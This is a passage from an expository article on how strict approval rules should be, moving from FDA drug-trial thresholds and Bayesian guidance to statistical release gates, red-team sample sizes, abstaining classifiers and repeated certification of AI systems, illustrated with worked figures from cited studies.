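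The argument also fails when the rule affects who applies. In Tetenov's model of drug approval, a strict enough test deters every company whose drug doesn't work. An official who judged each drug only by its probability of working would then approve even those that failed the trial, knowing that only companies with working drugs had applied. Once companies noticed, those with worthless drugs would apply too. The regulator therefore has to commit to the rule in advance and reject some drugs that it has good reason to think work.

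### Drug approval with the costs written in

The FDA's usual standard gives a drug with no effect at most a 2.5% chance of a positive result in a single trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this limit would be if the agency minimised expected loss instead. They assumed even odds that a drug works. For the harm per patient from approving a worthless drug, they used the average burden of adverse effects from medical treatment in the United States, 0.07 on a scale where death is 1. For the harm from rejecting a drug that works, they used the severity of the disease, based on its deaths and years of disability. This was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted losses during the trial, including those from delaying patients' access to a drug that works.

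The best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, more than eleven times the standard. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, about half the standard. The standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases examined and too lenient for 5, including diabetes and breast cancer. In the journal version of the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the conclusion hardly changed.

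The rule may be easier to judge after the trial result than before it, when a 27.9% chance of approving a worthless drug sounds reckless. With losses of 0.07 and 0.71, the rule amounts to approving a drug whenever the trial leaves it with more than a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 58%. A patient with advanced pancreatic cancer might well accept a 9% chance when there is no alternative, if the side effects are as mild as the loss of 0.07 implies.

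Montazerhodjat and Lo's threshold for pancreatic cancer would lower the success rate among approved drugs. In a trial of the size they recommend, with 1,027 patients in each group, their threshold detects 98.8% of working drugs, while the 2.5% standard would detect about 81%. If half of the drugs tested work, 78% of those approved under their threshold would work, compared with 97% under the standard. But the expected loss from wrong decisions would be nearly five times as large under the standard, because it rejects almost a fifth of the drugs that work.

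These results depend on the model's inputs. The loss from rejecting a working drug is set at the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. But the drug in the model has a small effect, one eighth of the usual variation between patients. If it would remove only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the model's formulas give a best threshold of about 3.5%, close to the current standard. On the other hand, every worthless drug in the model has side effects, which makes the thresholds stricter than they might otherwise be.

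The prior matters nearly as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the initial chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% moves the best threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%. Much of that increase occurs because the best trial size is smaller at the higher prior. With the trial size fixed, the threshold would rise only to about 33%. Still, because a slightly higher prior can nearly double the threshold, companies have a good reason to sound optimistic about their drugs.

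### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) would let some trials depart from the 2.5% limit. It describes three ways to define success in a Bayesian trial. The company can calibrate the trial so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of success. The FDA considers this suitable for complex adaptive designs and for priors that carry little information. The company can instead require a high enough posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. Or it can choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting both the harm from approving an ineffective drug and the harm from not approving an effective one.

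The dispute is mainly about priors that borrow from earlier studies. Suppose an earlier trial of the same drug, of the same size, found an effect two standard errors above zero. A company combines the two trials and claims success if there is at least a 97.5% probability that the effect is positive. The new trial then needs a result only 0.77 standard errors above zero, which a drug with no effect would achieve 22% of the time. Lowering that chance to 2.5% would require a result 1.96 standard errors above zero, the same threshold as without the earlier trial, so in this simple case the company can't both use the earlier evidence and keep the 2.5% limit on false positives.

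In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a comment in the medical journal JAMA, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek support giving up the guarantee in such cases. They argue, in effect, that the 22% is calculated by assuming the drug does nothing, and that substantial prior information may already contradict this assumption. They see a risk that companies will slip in optimistic priors, so they want companies to state the prior clearly and let reviewers assess how much it influenced the result.

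Scott Evans and three other biostatisticians took the opposite side in the same journal. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, they argued that wider use of Bayesian methods could compromise the safeguards that make trial results objective and replicable. Sander Greenland, an emeritus professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who once taught a workshop on Bayesian methods at the FDA, told Undark that he had reviewed studies whose priors were labelled "weakly informative" but leaned heavily towards one outcome. In a public comment, he asked the agency to require a table comparing the results implied by the prior alone, the trial data alone, and the two together. The table would let a reader with a different prior see how much of the conclusion came from the company's prior.

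The FDA's draft notes that the false positive rate in a Bayesian trial is calculated as a share of positive conclusions, rather than as a share of ineffective drugs, as in a conventional trial. One performance measure the agency suggests for Bayesian trials is the share of positive conclusions that are correct, which it calls "akin to calculating the positive predictive value for a diagnostic test". This is the success rate among approved cases, so it has the drawbacks already described. The draft pairs it with Bayesian power, the chance of success averaged over a prior, which would be low if hardly any drug could meet the criterion.

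Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, lists evaluation in advance among the agency's central demands on companies, too, along with explicit success criteria and well-justified priors. The draft distinguishes the prior a company will use to analyse its trial from those it uses to simulate how the trial would perform, and the agency wants the simulations to include pessimistic priors. A reviewer can then ask how often the company's rule would go wrong if the company is mistaken about its drug. This keeps much of what Wald wanted within a Bayesian analysis.

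It is less clear when each approach applies. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, asked the FDA to specify when it expects companies to calibrate to the 2.5% limit and when that is optional, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*. John Scott, a senior FDA official, acknowledged to Undark that the agency's divisions may answer structurally similar questions differently. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, when Harrell gave the talk *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026).

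The option closest to Montazerhodjat and Lo's proposal, weighing the two kinds of error, is the least developed. Witold Więcek, writing on a statistics blog soon after the draft came out, welcomed the passage on it but pointed out that it is only one paragraph long. He found it hard to imagine a company feeling confident enough to build a trial around it. The paragraph gives no figures for the harm from either error, so a company using it would have to propose its own and persuade the agency to accept them.

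## How strict a release gate for AI should be

A developer that can't put figures on the harm from releasing a bad model or blocking a good one can still set a target success rate for its releases, then choose the gate that meets it while releasing as many good models as possible. Pollanen calculates both error rates for gates that release an AI model if it passes at least *r* of *k* tests, so a team can see how requiring one more pass changes each rate. His calculations use assumed test error rates, not measurements from real release pipelines.

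### How the model works

The main example has 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 acceptable ones. An unacceptable model passes any given test 30% of the time, and an acceptable one fails it 5% of the time. If the tests err independently, an acceptable model passes all 20 tests with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and an unacceptable one with probability 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion.

Real tests seldom err independently, because a flaw that one benchmark misses tends to slip past similar benchmarks. To represent this, Pollanen gives each model a hidden score on each test:

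score = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Here θ is a random number drawn once per model and shared by all its tests, while ε is drawn afresh for each test. Both follow the standard bell curve. A model passes a test if its score is above a cut-off, which is set separately for good and bad models to produce the 30% and 5% error rates. When θ is high, the whole suite tends to miss a bad model's flaw, and nearly every test detects a good model's quality.

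The latent correlation, ρ, describes how test scores move together among good models alone or among bad models alone. At zero the tests are independent, and near 1 they are almost copies of one another. A team can't estimate ρ directly from leaderboard correlations, because benchmark scores also correlate across a mixed group of models when some models are better than others. ρ also differs from the correlation between pass/fail results. If half of the models in a class pass each test, a latent correlation of 0.5 produces a pass/fail correlation of one third.

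The model assumes that every test is a noisy measure of the same requirement. Pollanen says that requirements mandatory in their own right belong in separate checks, which every AI model must pass. A gate that allows three failures out of 20 therefore does not justify ignoring a failed test of something the developer has promised never to release.

### Why maximising the success rate means "pass every test"

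A team that maximises the success rate alone will require a pass on every test, because each extra required pass raises that rate. Pollanen proves this for suites in which ρ is the same for good and bad models. When tests are independent, for example, turning one failure into a pass multiplies the odds that a model is good by (0.95/0.30) × (0.70/0.05), or about 44. The models that only just clear a gate are therefore always the least likely of those approved to be good, and excluding them raises the success rate among the rest.

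With 20 independent tests, the figures are:

| Passes required | Success rate among approved models | Good models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.996 | 100.0% |
| 17 | 1.000 | 98.4% |
| 20 | 1.000 | 35.8% |

Raising the number of required passes from 17 to 20 prevents about one bad release in every 1,800 training sweeps of this size, but rejects about six more good models in each sweep.

Pollanen instead proposes setting a target for the success rate and choosing the most lenient gate that meets it. For a 99% target, that gate requires 15 passes and keeps practically every good model. If no gate meets the target, he wants the team to say so rather than treat the strictest gate as good enough.

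This is a large improvement, but the target applies only to the average of the approved models. Under his assumptions, a model that passes exactly 15 of the 20 tests has only a 38% chance of being good. The gate can approve such models and still meet the target because they are rare and nearly all good models pass more tests. Someone who weighed the two errors directly, as in the previous section, would require 16 passes if a false approval did between 0.6 and about 27 times as much harm as a wrongful withholding, and at least 17 if it did more. Requiring all 20 would be best only if a false approval did more than about 2.3 million times as much harm.

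### When tests miss the same flaws

Correlation removes most of this freedom. At ρ = 0.3, the strictest gate, which requires all 20 passes, has a success rate of only 86% and keeps 56% of good models, so no gate on those 20 tests reaches 99%. The team could add tests, and the table shows how many it would need if it required a pass on every one. The last column gives the largest share of good models that any gate could keep at a 99% success rate, with an unlimited number of such tests and the best possible pass mark. Its values follow from Pollanen's equations but aren't in his paper.

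| Latent correlation | Tests needed for 99% if all must pass | Good models kept | Most that any gate could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% | 13% |

At low correlations, good models are lost because the gate is strict, and a more lenient gate on a longer suite would save most of them. At a correlation of 0.5, the problem is the tests, because about 1 bad model in 740 has a θ above 3 and passes each test about 99% of the time, as a typical good model does. A pool of 1,000 bad models will contain one or two of these, against only 10 good ones. More tests of the same kind can't tell them apart, so the only way to reach 99% is to reject most of the good models too. The developer would do better to look for a test that fails in different ways from the existing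 ones.

A team can easily get ρ wrong. In Pollanen's worked case, a team has 500 checkpoints, of which 10 are good, and 12 tests that it guesses have a correlation of 0.2. If it requires all 12 passes, it expects a 94% success rate and 0.4 bad releases. If the correlation is really 0.4, the same gate has a 62% success rate and an average of 4.3 bad releases. By comparison, if the guess is correct but the team requires only 11 passes, the success rate falls only to 79%.

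These results depend on the single shared θ. In a real suite, tests may fail together for several separate reasons, such as some reusing the same data and others measuring the same skill. Correlation can even help, as in Pollanen's example of two tests that always agree on good models and always disagree on bad ones. If good and bad models each pass either test half the time, each test is useless alone, but the pair separates good models from bad ones perfectly.

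### Certifying a gate with labelled models

Pollanen's certification method, which doesn't use θ or ρ, tests gates on models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. The team runs these models through a shortlist of gates it fixed beforehand and counts how many of each kind pass each gate. From these counts, it calculates an upper bound on each gate's false approval rate and a lower bound on the share of good models approved.

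The bounds are Clopper–Pearson, or exact binomial, bounds, which are calculated from the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation to it. The upper bound on the false approval rate is the highest rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still have some small chance of occurring. The 20 gates on the shortlist have 40 bounds in total. If the team accepts a 5% risk that at least one of them is wrong, each can have a 0.125% risk. All 40 then hold together with at least 95% probability, so the guarantee still applies if the team chooses whichever gate looks best.

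The final step puts the two bounds into the precision formula:

guaranteed success rate = L / (L + Ω × U)

L is the lower bound on the share of good models kept, U is the upper bound on the false approval rate, and Ω is the number of bad models per good one in the pool. The team has to know or bound Ω separately, because it chose how many good and bad models to test and so can't estimate Ω from the test set. Because L is a guaranteed minimum, the certificate limits both the rejection of good models and the approval of bad ones.

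Showing that a gate is strict enough takes a lot of data. Suppose Ω is 100, the target is 99%, and the team has already shown that a gate keeps at least 30% of good models. The formula then requires a false approval rate of at most 1 in 33,000. Even if the gate rejects every bad model tested, the team needs to test roughly 221,000 of them, about 6.7 times 33,000, before chance is an unlikely enough explanation for the result. For a gate that keeps only 9.7% of good models, the number is about 682,000. Checkpoints from the same training run don't automatically count as separate observations, so saving more of them may not help.

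Most of this burden comes from the mix of good and bad models in the pool. If there were four good models for every bad one, as in Rule A's pool, the same calculation would require about 550 bad models instead of 221,000. That is feasible for small models but far more than a company that releases a few large models each year could gather.

The certificate is a simple case of a general method for machine learning systems set out in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each possible setting of a system, the analyst assumes that the error rate is above the limit and calculates how likely the observed number of errors, or fewer, would then be. A setting passes only if this probability is very low, after adjusting for the number of settings tried. The analyst can then pick any setting that passed, using the same data to decide which is most useful.

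The simplest allowance divides the accepted risk equally among the settings. Developers often need fewer bad models if they order the settings beforehand, say from strictest to most lenient, test each at the full risk and stop at the first failure. In Pollanen's example, this would cut the requirement from 221,000 bad models to about 122,000, which is still more than most developers could obtain.

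The method can also limit wrongful withholding directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an image classifier that declines pictures unlike those it was trained on. They required it to decline at most 5% of pictures like its training pictures, and to leave the right label out of its set of labels for at most 1% of the pictures it accepted. With 8,000 labelled pictures, the method met both limits at the guaranteed 90% confidence, and the classifier still declined more than 99% of pictures from a different collection.

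### Guarantees that cover only released answers

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use the same kind of testing but deliberately control only the error rate among released answers. In their system, one AI model answers a question and another, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, the first model revises its answer. If no answer reaches the threshold within a set number of rounds, a human expert takes over the question. Each release rule combines a threshold (0.90, 0.95 or 1.00) with a limit of one to ten rounds, which makes 30 possible rules.

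With at least 90% probability, no more than 5% of the answers the chosen rule releases are wrong. This guarantee doesn't apply to any particular answer. It holds even if the verifier's scores are inaccurate, because experts check the answers each rule would release.

To collect the data, the organisation randomly assigns each trial question to one of the three thresholds and runs the system until an answer passes or the rounds run out. If an answer passes, an expert marks it right or wrong. If none does, the organisation records this without having any answers marked. Each marked answer counts as evidence for every rule that has the same threshold and allows enough rounds to have released it. The method then chooses the rule that released the largest share of trial questions among those that pass the statistical test. If no rule passes the test, every question goes to an expert.

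Experts can save work by skipping answers that no rule would release, because those answers can't affect the error rate among released ones. But the data then have selective labels by design, so the organisation can't tell from them how many good answers it is withholding.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, using corrected benchmark answers in place of the experts' marks. The method released answers to an average of 2.5% of the test questions with 1,000 marks and 24.2% with 5,000. About 1.2% of released answers were wrong, well below the 5% limit. In 29 of 30 repetitions with 5,000 marks, the method chose the same rule, which allowed ten rounds but required a perfect score. On the 1,000 test questions, this rule released 250 answers, of which 3 were wrong.

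The paper reports how many answers the system withheld but not how many of those were right, though another of its results allows an estimate. On the questions used for calibration, 88.65% of answers were correct by the tenth round. If the same was true of the test questions, which came from the same random split, about 886 of the 1,000 had a correct answer by then. The rule released answers to only 250 questions, so at least 636 of the 750 it sent to experts already had a correct AI answer. That is a wrongful withholding rate of at least about 72% of the 886 correct answers.

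Whether that is too high depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the value of an expert's time. A simpler rule in the same experiment released an answer once it had scored at least 0.95 in five consecutive rounds. It released 769 answers, of which 5.7% were wrong, above the 5% limit. Compared with the chosen rule, it released about 478 more correct answers and 41 more wrong ones. It would be better for an organisation that considers a wrong answer less than about 12 times as bad as sending an expert a question that had already been answered correctly.

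Cho and Sun had correctness labels for every answer in every round, so they could have reported the wrongful withholding rate. An organisation using the method could estimate it with little extra work, because experts already have to answer the withheld questions. For a random sample of those questions, they could compare their answers with the AI's last attempts.

The method can also fail to approve a good rule. On a harder set of questions, the rule requiring a perfect score had an error rate of about 1.5% in the calibration data, but the method never approved it at the 5% limit in 30 repetitions with 800 marked answers each. By the method's formula, approval would have required 88 marked answers with perfect scores and no errors, and perfect scores were uncommon. At a 10% limit, which required only 43 such answers, the method approved the rule in 22 of the 30 repetitions. The statistical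 guarantee limits the chance of approving a bad rule, but the chance of rejecting a good one depends on how many answers the organisation marks.

### Risk and coverage

Researchers have a standard way to evaluate classifiers that can decline to answer when unsure. They measure *coverage*, the share of cases that the classifier answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. Here, each answer is a candidate for approval and a correct answer is an acceptable one, so selective risk is one minus the success rate among approved cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes how declining more cases lowers selective risk but also lowers coverage. A risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off for every possible cut-off for answering.

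The previous section divided Rule A's test results into four groups, from clear pass to clear fail. Approving only the clear passes, then adding one group at a time, gives four points on such a curve.

| Results approved | Coverage | Selective risk | Bad approvals as a share of all candidates | Wrongful withholding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear passes only | 55% | 1.8% | 1% | 32.5% |
| All passes (Rule A) | 76% | 5.3% | 4% | 10% |
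| All but clear fails | 85% | 8.2% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Everything | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the quantity in the fourth column *generalized risk* in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They accept selective risk as the right figure for telling a patient how far to trust an answer the system has already given, but they object to using it to compare whole systems, which researchers commonly do by averaging it over all levels of coverage.

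Suppose a classifier gives 20 answers, one of which is wrong. If the wrong answer is also the most confident, selective risk is 100% when the classifier gives only that answer, 50% when it gives two, and so on down to 5% when it gives all 20. The average is 18%. If the wrong answer is tenth in order of confidence, the average is 3.8%. Moving the error from tenth to first therefore makes the classifier look nearly five times as bad. Averaging generalized risk instead gives 5% when the error is first and 2.75% when it is tenth, so the confident error still counts for more, but less than twice as much.

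Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods of scoring confidence on six sets of images. Changing the average in this way changed which methods were in the top three on five of the six sets. On one set, the usual average gave a better score to a method that was worse both at classifying images and at ranking its answers by confidence. The other method scored worse because a few of its 446 mistakes were confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

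Neither kind of risk counts correct answers that the classifier withheld. Readers can work out their share from the full curve, because its last point gives the error rate when the classifier answers everything. In the table, 20% of all candidates are bad and Rule A approves 4%, so it withholds the other 16%. It withholds 24% in total, so the remaining 8% are good candidates, or a tenth of all the good ones. Readers cannot do this calculation if a paper reports only one point, such as the selective risk at 70% coverage. A researcher using a benchmark has every answer and can draw the whole curve, but a customer testing a commercial system that hides its declined answers can draw it only up to the coverage the vendor chose.

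### Scoring the answers a classifier declined to give

The *counterfactual score* is meant for that customer. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, define it as the average score a classifier would have had if it couldn't abstain. If the score is accuracy, this is the base rate of acceptable answers, which is missing from the record of approved cases. With that rate, the customer can calculate both error rates.

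In one example, classifier A faces 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. It answers all the easy cases correctly, abstains on 40 of the hard ones, and gets 8 of the other 10 right. Its success rate among answered cases is 58/60, or 97%. The customer can see that A answers one hard case in five, so each answered hard case counts as five. The 8 correct answers on hard cases then count as 40, for an estimated total of 90 correct out of 100. A therefore withheld 32 of its 90 correct answers, a wrongful withholding rate of 36%.

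Classifier B is the same as A, except that it gets only 60% of hard cases right. Its success rate among answered cases is 56/60, or 93.3%, which is 3.3 points below A's, but its counterfactual score is 80%, 10 points below A's. B's wrongful withholding rate is lower, at 30%, because fewer of the answers it withholds are correct. An older measure that gives credit for abstaining on cases the classifier would have got wrong ranks B above A. That measure suits someone who wants to know whether a classifier abstains on the right cases, but A is the better choice for someone who may later need the withheld answers.

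The estimate depends on two conditions. First, among cases with the same inputs, those the classifier answers must be no easier than those it declines. This holds if the test data played no part in the classifier's training, because its decision to abstain then can't be based on the right answer. Second, the classifier must have some chance of answering every kind of case. If it always declines a certain kind, data on other cases can't show how accurate its hidden answers to that kind are. Most commercial systems abstain whenever their confidence is below a fixed threshold, so they fail the second condition.

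Real data aren't divided into easy and hard cases, so Choe and colleagues estimate how likely the classifier was to answer each case and how well it would have done. They combine the two estimates so that errors in one matter less if the other is good. In 1,000 simulations using flexible models for both estimates, their 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two classifiers' scores missed the true value 5% of the time, as intended. With simple linear models, which couldn't fit the pattern of abstentions, the intervals missed every time. In the same simulation, the classifiers scored 0.86 and 0.81 on the cases they answered, but 0.86 and 0.74 on all cases.

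Choe and colleagues also tried the method on real images, with two classifiers that differed only in their abstention thresholds. The one that abstained more scored higher on the cases it answered, but the method correctly found no difference between their counterfactual scores. Both classifiers used fixed thresholds, which broke the second condition. Choe and colleagues explain that the method still worked because the two classifiers happened to do about equally well on the cases they declined, so this result doesn't show that the condition is safe to ignore.

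They propose that regulators require vendors to reveal a small random share of the answers their systems would otherwise withhold. Only the evaluators would see these answers, and the vendor wouldn't have to hand over the classifier. In support, they cite a US road safety investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which they say found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash. A safety record that counts only the time when the system was in control would leave those crashes out.

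## Small test sets, repeated attempts and chosen winners

An approval rule can approve bad candidates far more often than its stated false approval rate suggests. A short test can miss a rare failure. A bad candidate that gets several attempts has several chances to pass by luck, and a developer that tests many candidates and keeps the top scorer tends to keep a lucky one. The stated rate may be correct for a single candidate that takes a long enough test once, but developers often don't use the test that way.

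### A clean result on a short test

Suppose a developer releases a model only if it gives no harmful answer to any of n test prompts. If the model answers a share p of such prompts harmfully, its chance of getting through one prompt without harm is 1 − p. When the prompts are independent, these chances multiply:

chance of no harmful answer in n prompts = (1 − p)^n

This is the false approval rate for models with a harm rate of p, if the developer considers that rate unacceptable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates it for several public collections of harmful requests, including StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and AdvBench (520). The largest collection it examines has 2,100 prompts.

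| True harm rate | Clean result on 313 prompts | On 520 | On 2,100 | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

A test that reliably catches a harm rate of 1 in 100 will therefore almost always miss a rate of 1 in 10,000. The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate when a test finds no harm. After 520 prompts with no harm, the highest rate that would still give that result at least 5% of the time is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound in the previous section, and 3/n approximates it well. A developer whose limit is 1 in 1,000 can't claim to have met it from this result, because the bound is nearly six times as high.

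A longer test that still tolerates no harmful answers can lead the developer to withhold many safer models. With 2,995 prompts, the developer would approve only 5% of models with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, but would also withhold 78% of models with half that rate and 26% of models with a tenth of it. If those models are acceptable, the developer needs an even longer test that allows a few harmful answers.

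The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on which harm rates are being compared. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, while the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. Even one harmful answer would still favour 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five on average.

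### When the trials are not independent

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The usual adjustment divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. This adjustment is only approximate for rare failures, and a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between templates, is more accurate. Under the beta-binomial with the same correlation, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 77% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, compared with 59% if the prompts were independent.

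It can also be unclear what counts as a trial. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and its model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of the prompts, or 1.2%. The share of responses that were harmful matters more to users. Each of the 4 prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so that share could be from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

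When a human tester tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last answer, the prompts form a single attempt and count as one trial. One such campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a hypothetical campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the result favors safety as strongly as about 4,400 harmless answers would favor a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%.

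As a release gate, this campaign would have a false approval rate of 10% and a wrongful withholding rate of 10%. A campaign that succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones would have the same false approval rate but would withhold 85% of the safe models. If a developer reports only the 90%, outsiders cannot tell the two campaigns apart. Measuring even that figure requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and the paper finds that laboratories almost never report the result.

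More trials don't help if the test prompts differ from what the model will face in use. The paper compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers type. No large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

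### Testing until something passes

Rule A, the example from earlier sections, approves 20% of unacceptable candidates. If the developer reruns the tests after each failure, and errors are independent across runs, an unacceptable candidate's chance of passing at least once in k runs is 1 − 0.8^k. That is 49% for three runs and 89% for ten.

Retesting helps good candidates too. Three runs cut Rule A's wrongful withholding rate from 10% to 0.1%. In Rule A's original pool, the success rate among approved cases falls only from 94.7% to 89.1%, even though the false approval rate more than doubles.

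The increase is smaller if a candidate tends to get the same result each time. It can be large for an AI system that writes a new answer after every failure, or for a developer that alters a delayed model and submits it again. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, also by Cho and Sun, proves that a bad candidate that can keep trying is certain to pass eventually if its chance of passing never drops below some fixed level, however small.

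One remedy is to divide the allowed risk equally among the attempts, as Pollanen does among gates. This requires a limit on the number of attempts, and the standard for each attempt may be too strict for any result to meet.

### How an e-process allows for repeated looks

An *e-process* combines the results of all attempts into one running score. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the candidate is bad:

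1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each test, the developer multiplies the score by a number that depends on the result. It sets the multipliers so that, if the candidate is bad, they average no more than 1 whatever has happened so far.
3. The developer approves the candidate if the score ever reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false approval rate it will accept.

For example, suppose a bad candidate passes a test 20% of the time and a good one passes 90% of the time. The developer triples the score after a pass and halves it after a fail. For a bad candidate, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. With α at 10%, the score has to reach 10. From a starting score of 1, two passes bring it only to 9, three passes bring it to 27, and three passes and a fail bring it to 13.5.

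Under Ville's inequality, a bad candidate's score has at most an α probability of ever reaching 1/α, however many tests the candidate takes. To see why, imagine 1,000 bad candidates that each start with a score of 1 and stop testing if they reach 10. Their total score starts at 1,000 and can't grow on average. Each candidate that stops has a score of at least 10, so on average at most 100 can stop. Chugg and colleagues' scoring scheme for drug trials relies on the same result.

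Within four tests, this e-process approves 95% of good candidates and 2.7% of bad ones. Testing until the first pass would approve nearly all the good candidates but also 59% of the bad ones.

### A trial on coding tasks

Cho and Sun tried the idea on a small AI model that writes Python programs. For each task, the model wrote ten programs in turn. The release rule was given each program's results on 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. In the final evaluation, at least one of the ten programs passed every hidden test for 148 of the 178 tasks. Cho and Sun classed these tasks as solvable and the other 30 as unsolvable. Releasing any program for an unsolvable task counted as an error.

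They first collected 170 scores from wrong programs that had done relatively well on the visible tests. The rule compares each new program's score with these, and raises the running score more when fewer of the wrong programs did as well. A perfect score was fairly weak evidence, because 24 of the 170 were perfect. Each perfect score multiplies the running score by about 1.56, so a task needs six in a row to reach 10. No single score is strong enough for the 10% level, so a rule that required one would never release anything.

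The table compares the e-process with two simpler rules. One releases a program when the model's confidence in it is high, and the other when the visible test score has stayed high for two programs in a row.

| Rule | Released, of 30 unsolvable tasks | Released, of 148 solvable tasks | Wrong programs among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 23 (76.67%) | 116 (78.38%) | 14 |
| Stable test score | 7 (23.33%) | 138 (93.24%) | 4 |
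| E-process, α = 10% | 0 | 114 (77.03%) | 0 |

The confidence rule is worse than the stability rule in every column. The e-process released 20 fewer correct programs and 11 fewer wrong ones than the stability rule, so it is the better choice if releasing a wrong program is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as losing a correct one. Of the programs the stability rule released, 92% were correct, but it is hard to tell from this figure that the rule also released a program for nearly a quarter of the unsolvable tasks.

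Another small test, of 30 tasks, had no false releases. By the same formula as before, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%, just below the method's stated limit of 10%.

The zero also depended on stopping after ten programs. On one unsolvable task, the model kept writing programs that passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, and the running score had reached 5.5 by the tenth program. At that pace, the score would have exceeded 10 on the fourteenth. Ville's inequality allows for this on some tasks, but it applies only if a bad candidate's multipliers average no more than 1 whatever the earlier results. That condition looks doubtful when a model repeats the same mistake, because after several scores of 29, another is to be expected.

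Raising α to 20% produced one false release in the 30 tasks, as did using a more aggressive betting formula with α still at 10%. The choice of wrong programs for comparison also matters. In a separate set of tasks, comparing with every wrong program, including obviously poor ones, made the scores on unsolvable tasks look unusually good. These scores reached the 20% significance level 42% of the time, when a valid comparison would allow at most 20%.

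### From false releases to failures among released answers

To convert their guarantee into a limit on failures among released answers, Cho and Sun need two more figures. Let u be the share of tasks that are unsolvable and s the share of solvable tasks on which the system releases an answer. If every answer released on a solvable task is correct, then:

failure rate among released answers ≤ uα / [uα + (1 − u)s]

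If a share r of the answers released on solvable tasks are wrong, the limit becomes r plus (1 − r) times this amount.

In the coding experiment, u was 17%, s was 77% and r was zero, so the limit is 2.6% when α is 10%. The limit would be 11.5% if half the tasks were unsolvable and 54% if nine in ten were. It rises with the share of unsolvable tasks because it comes from the precision formula in the first section, with α in place of the false approval rate.

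### Certifying the same system again and again

Some systems need repeated approval, for instance because a regulator withdraws a certificate when conditions change. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated 24 audits of a system, with 400 trials in each. At each audit, the system's failure rate had a 70% chance of being 2%, which was acceptable. Otherwise it was 5%, just high enough to be unacceptable.

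He compared three ways of setting the risk of a false certification. The auditor can allow a 5% risk at every audit, or start at 2.5% and halve the risk at each later audit so that the total never exceeds 5%. The third way, *alpha-investing*, treats the allowed risk as a balance that the auditor draws on at each audit and adds to after each certification.

| Schedule | Any false certification in 24 audits | Acceptable systems certified | False certifications as a share of all certifications (approximate) |
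|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 23.1% | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| Halving | 1.0% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 92.1% | 2.7% |

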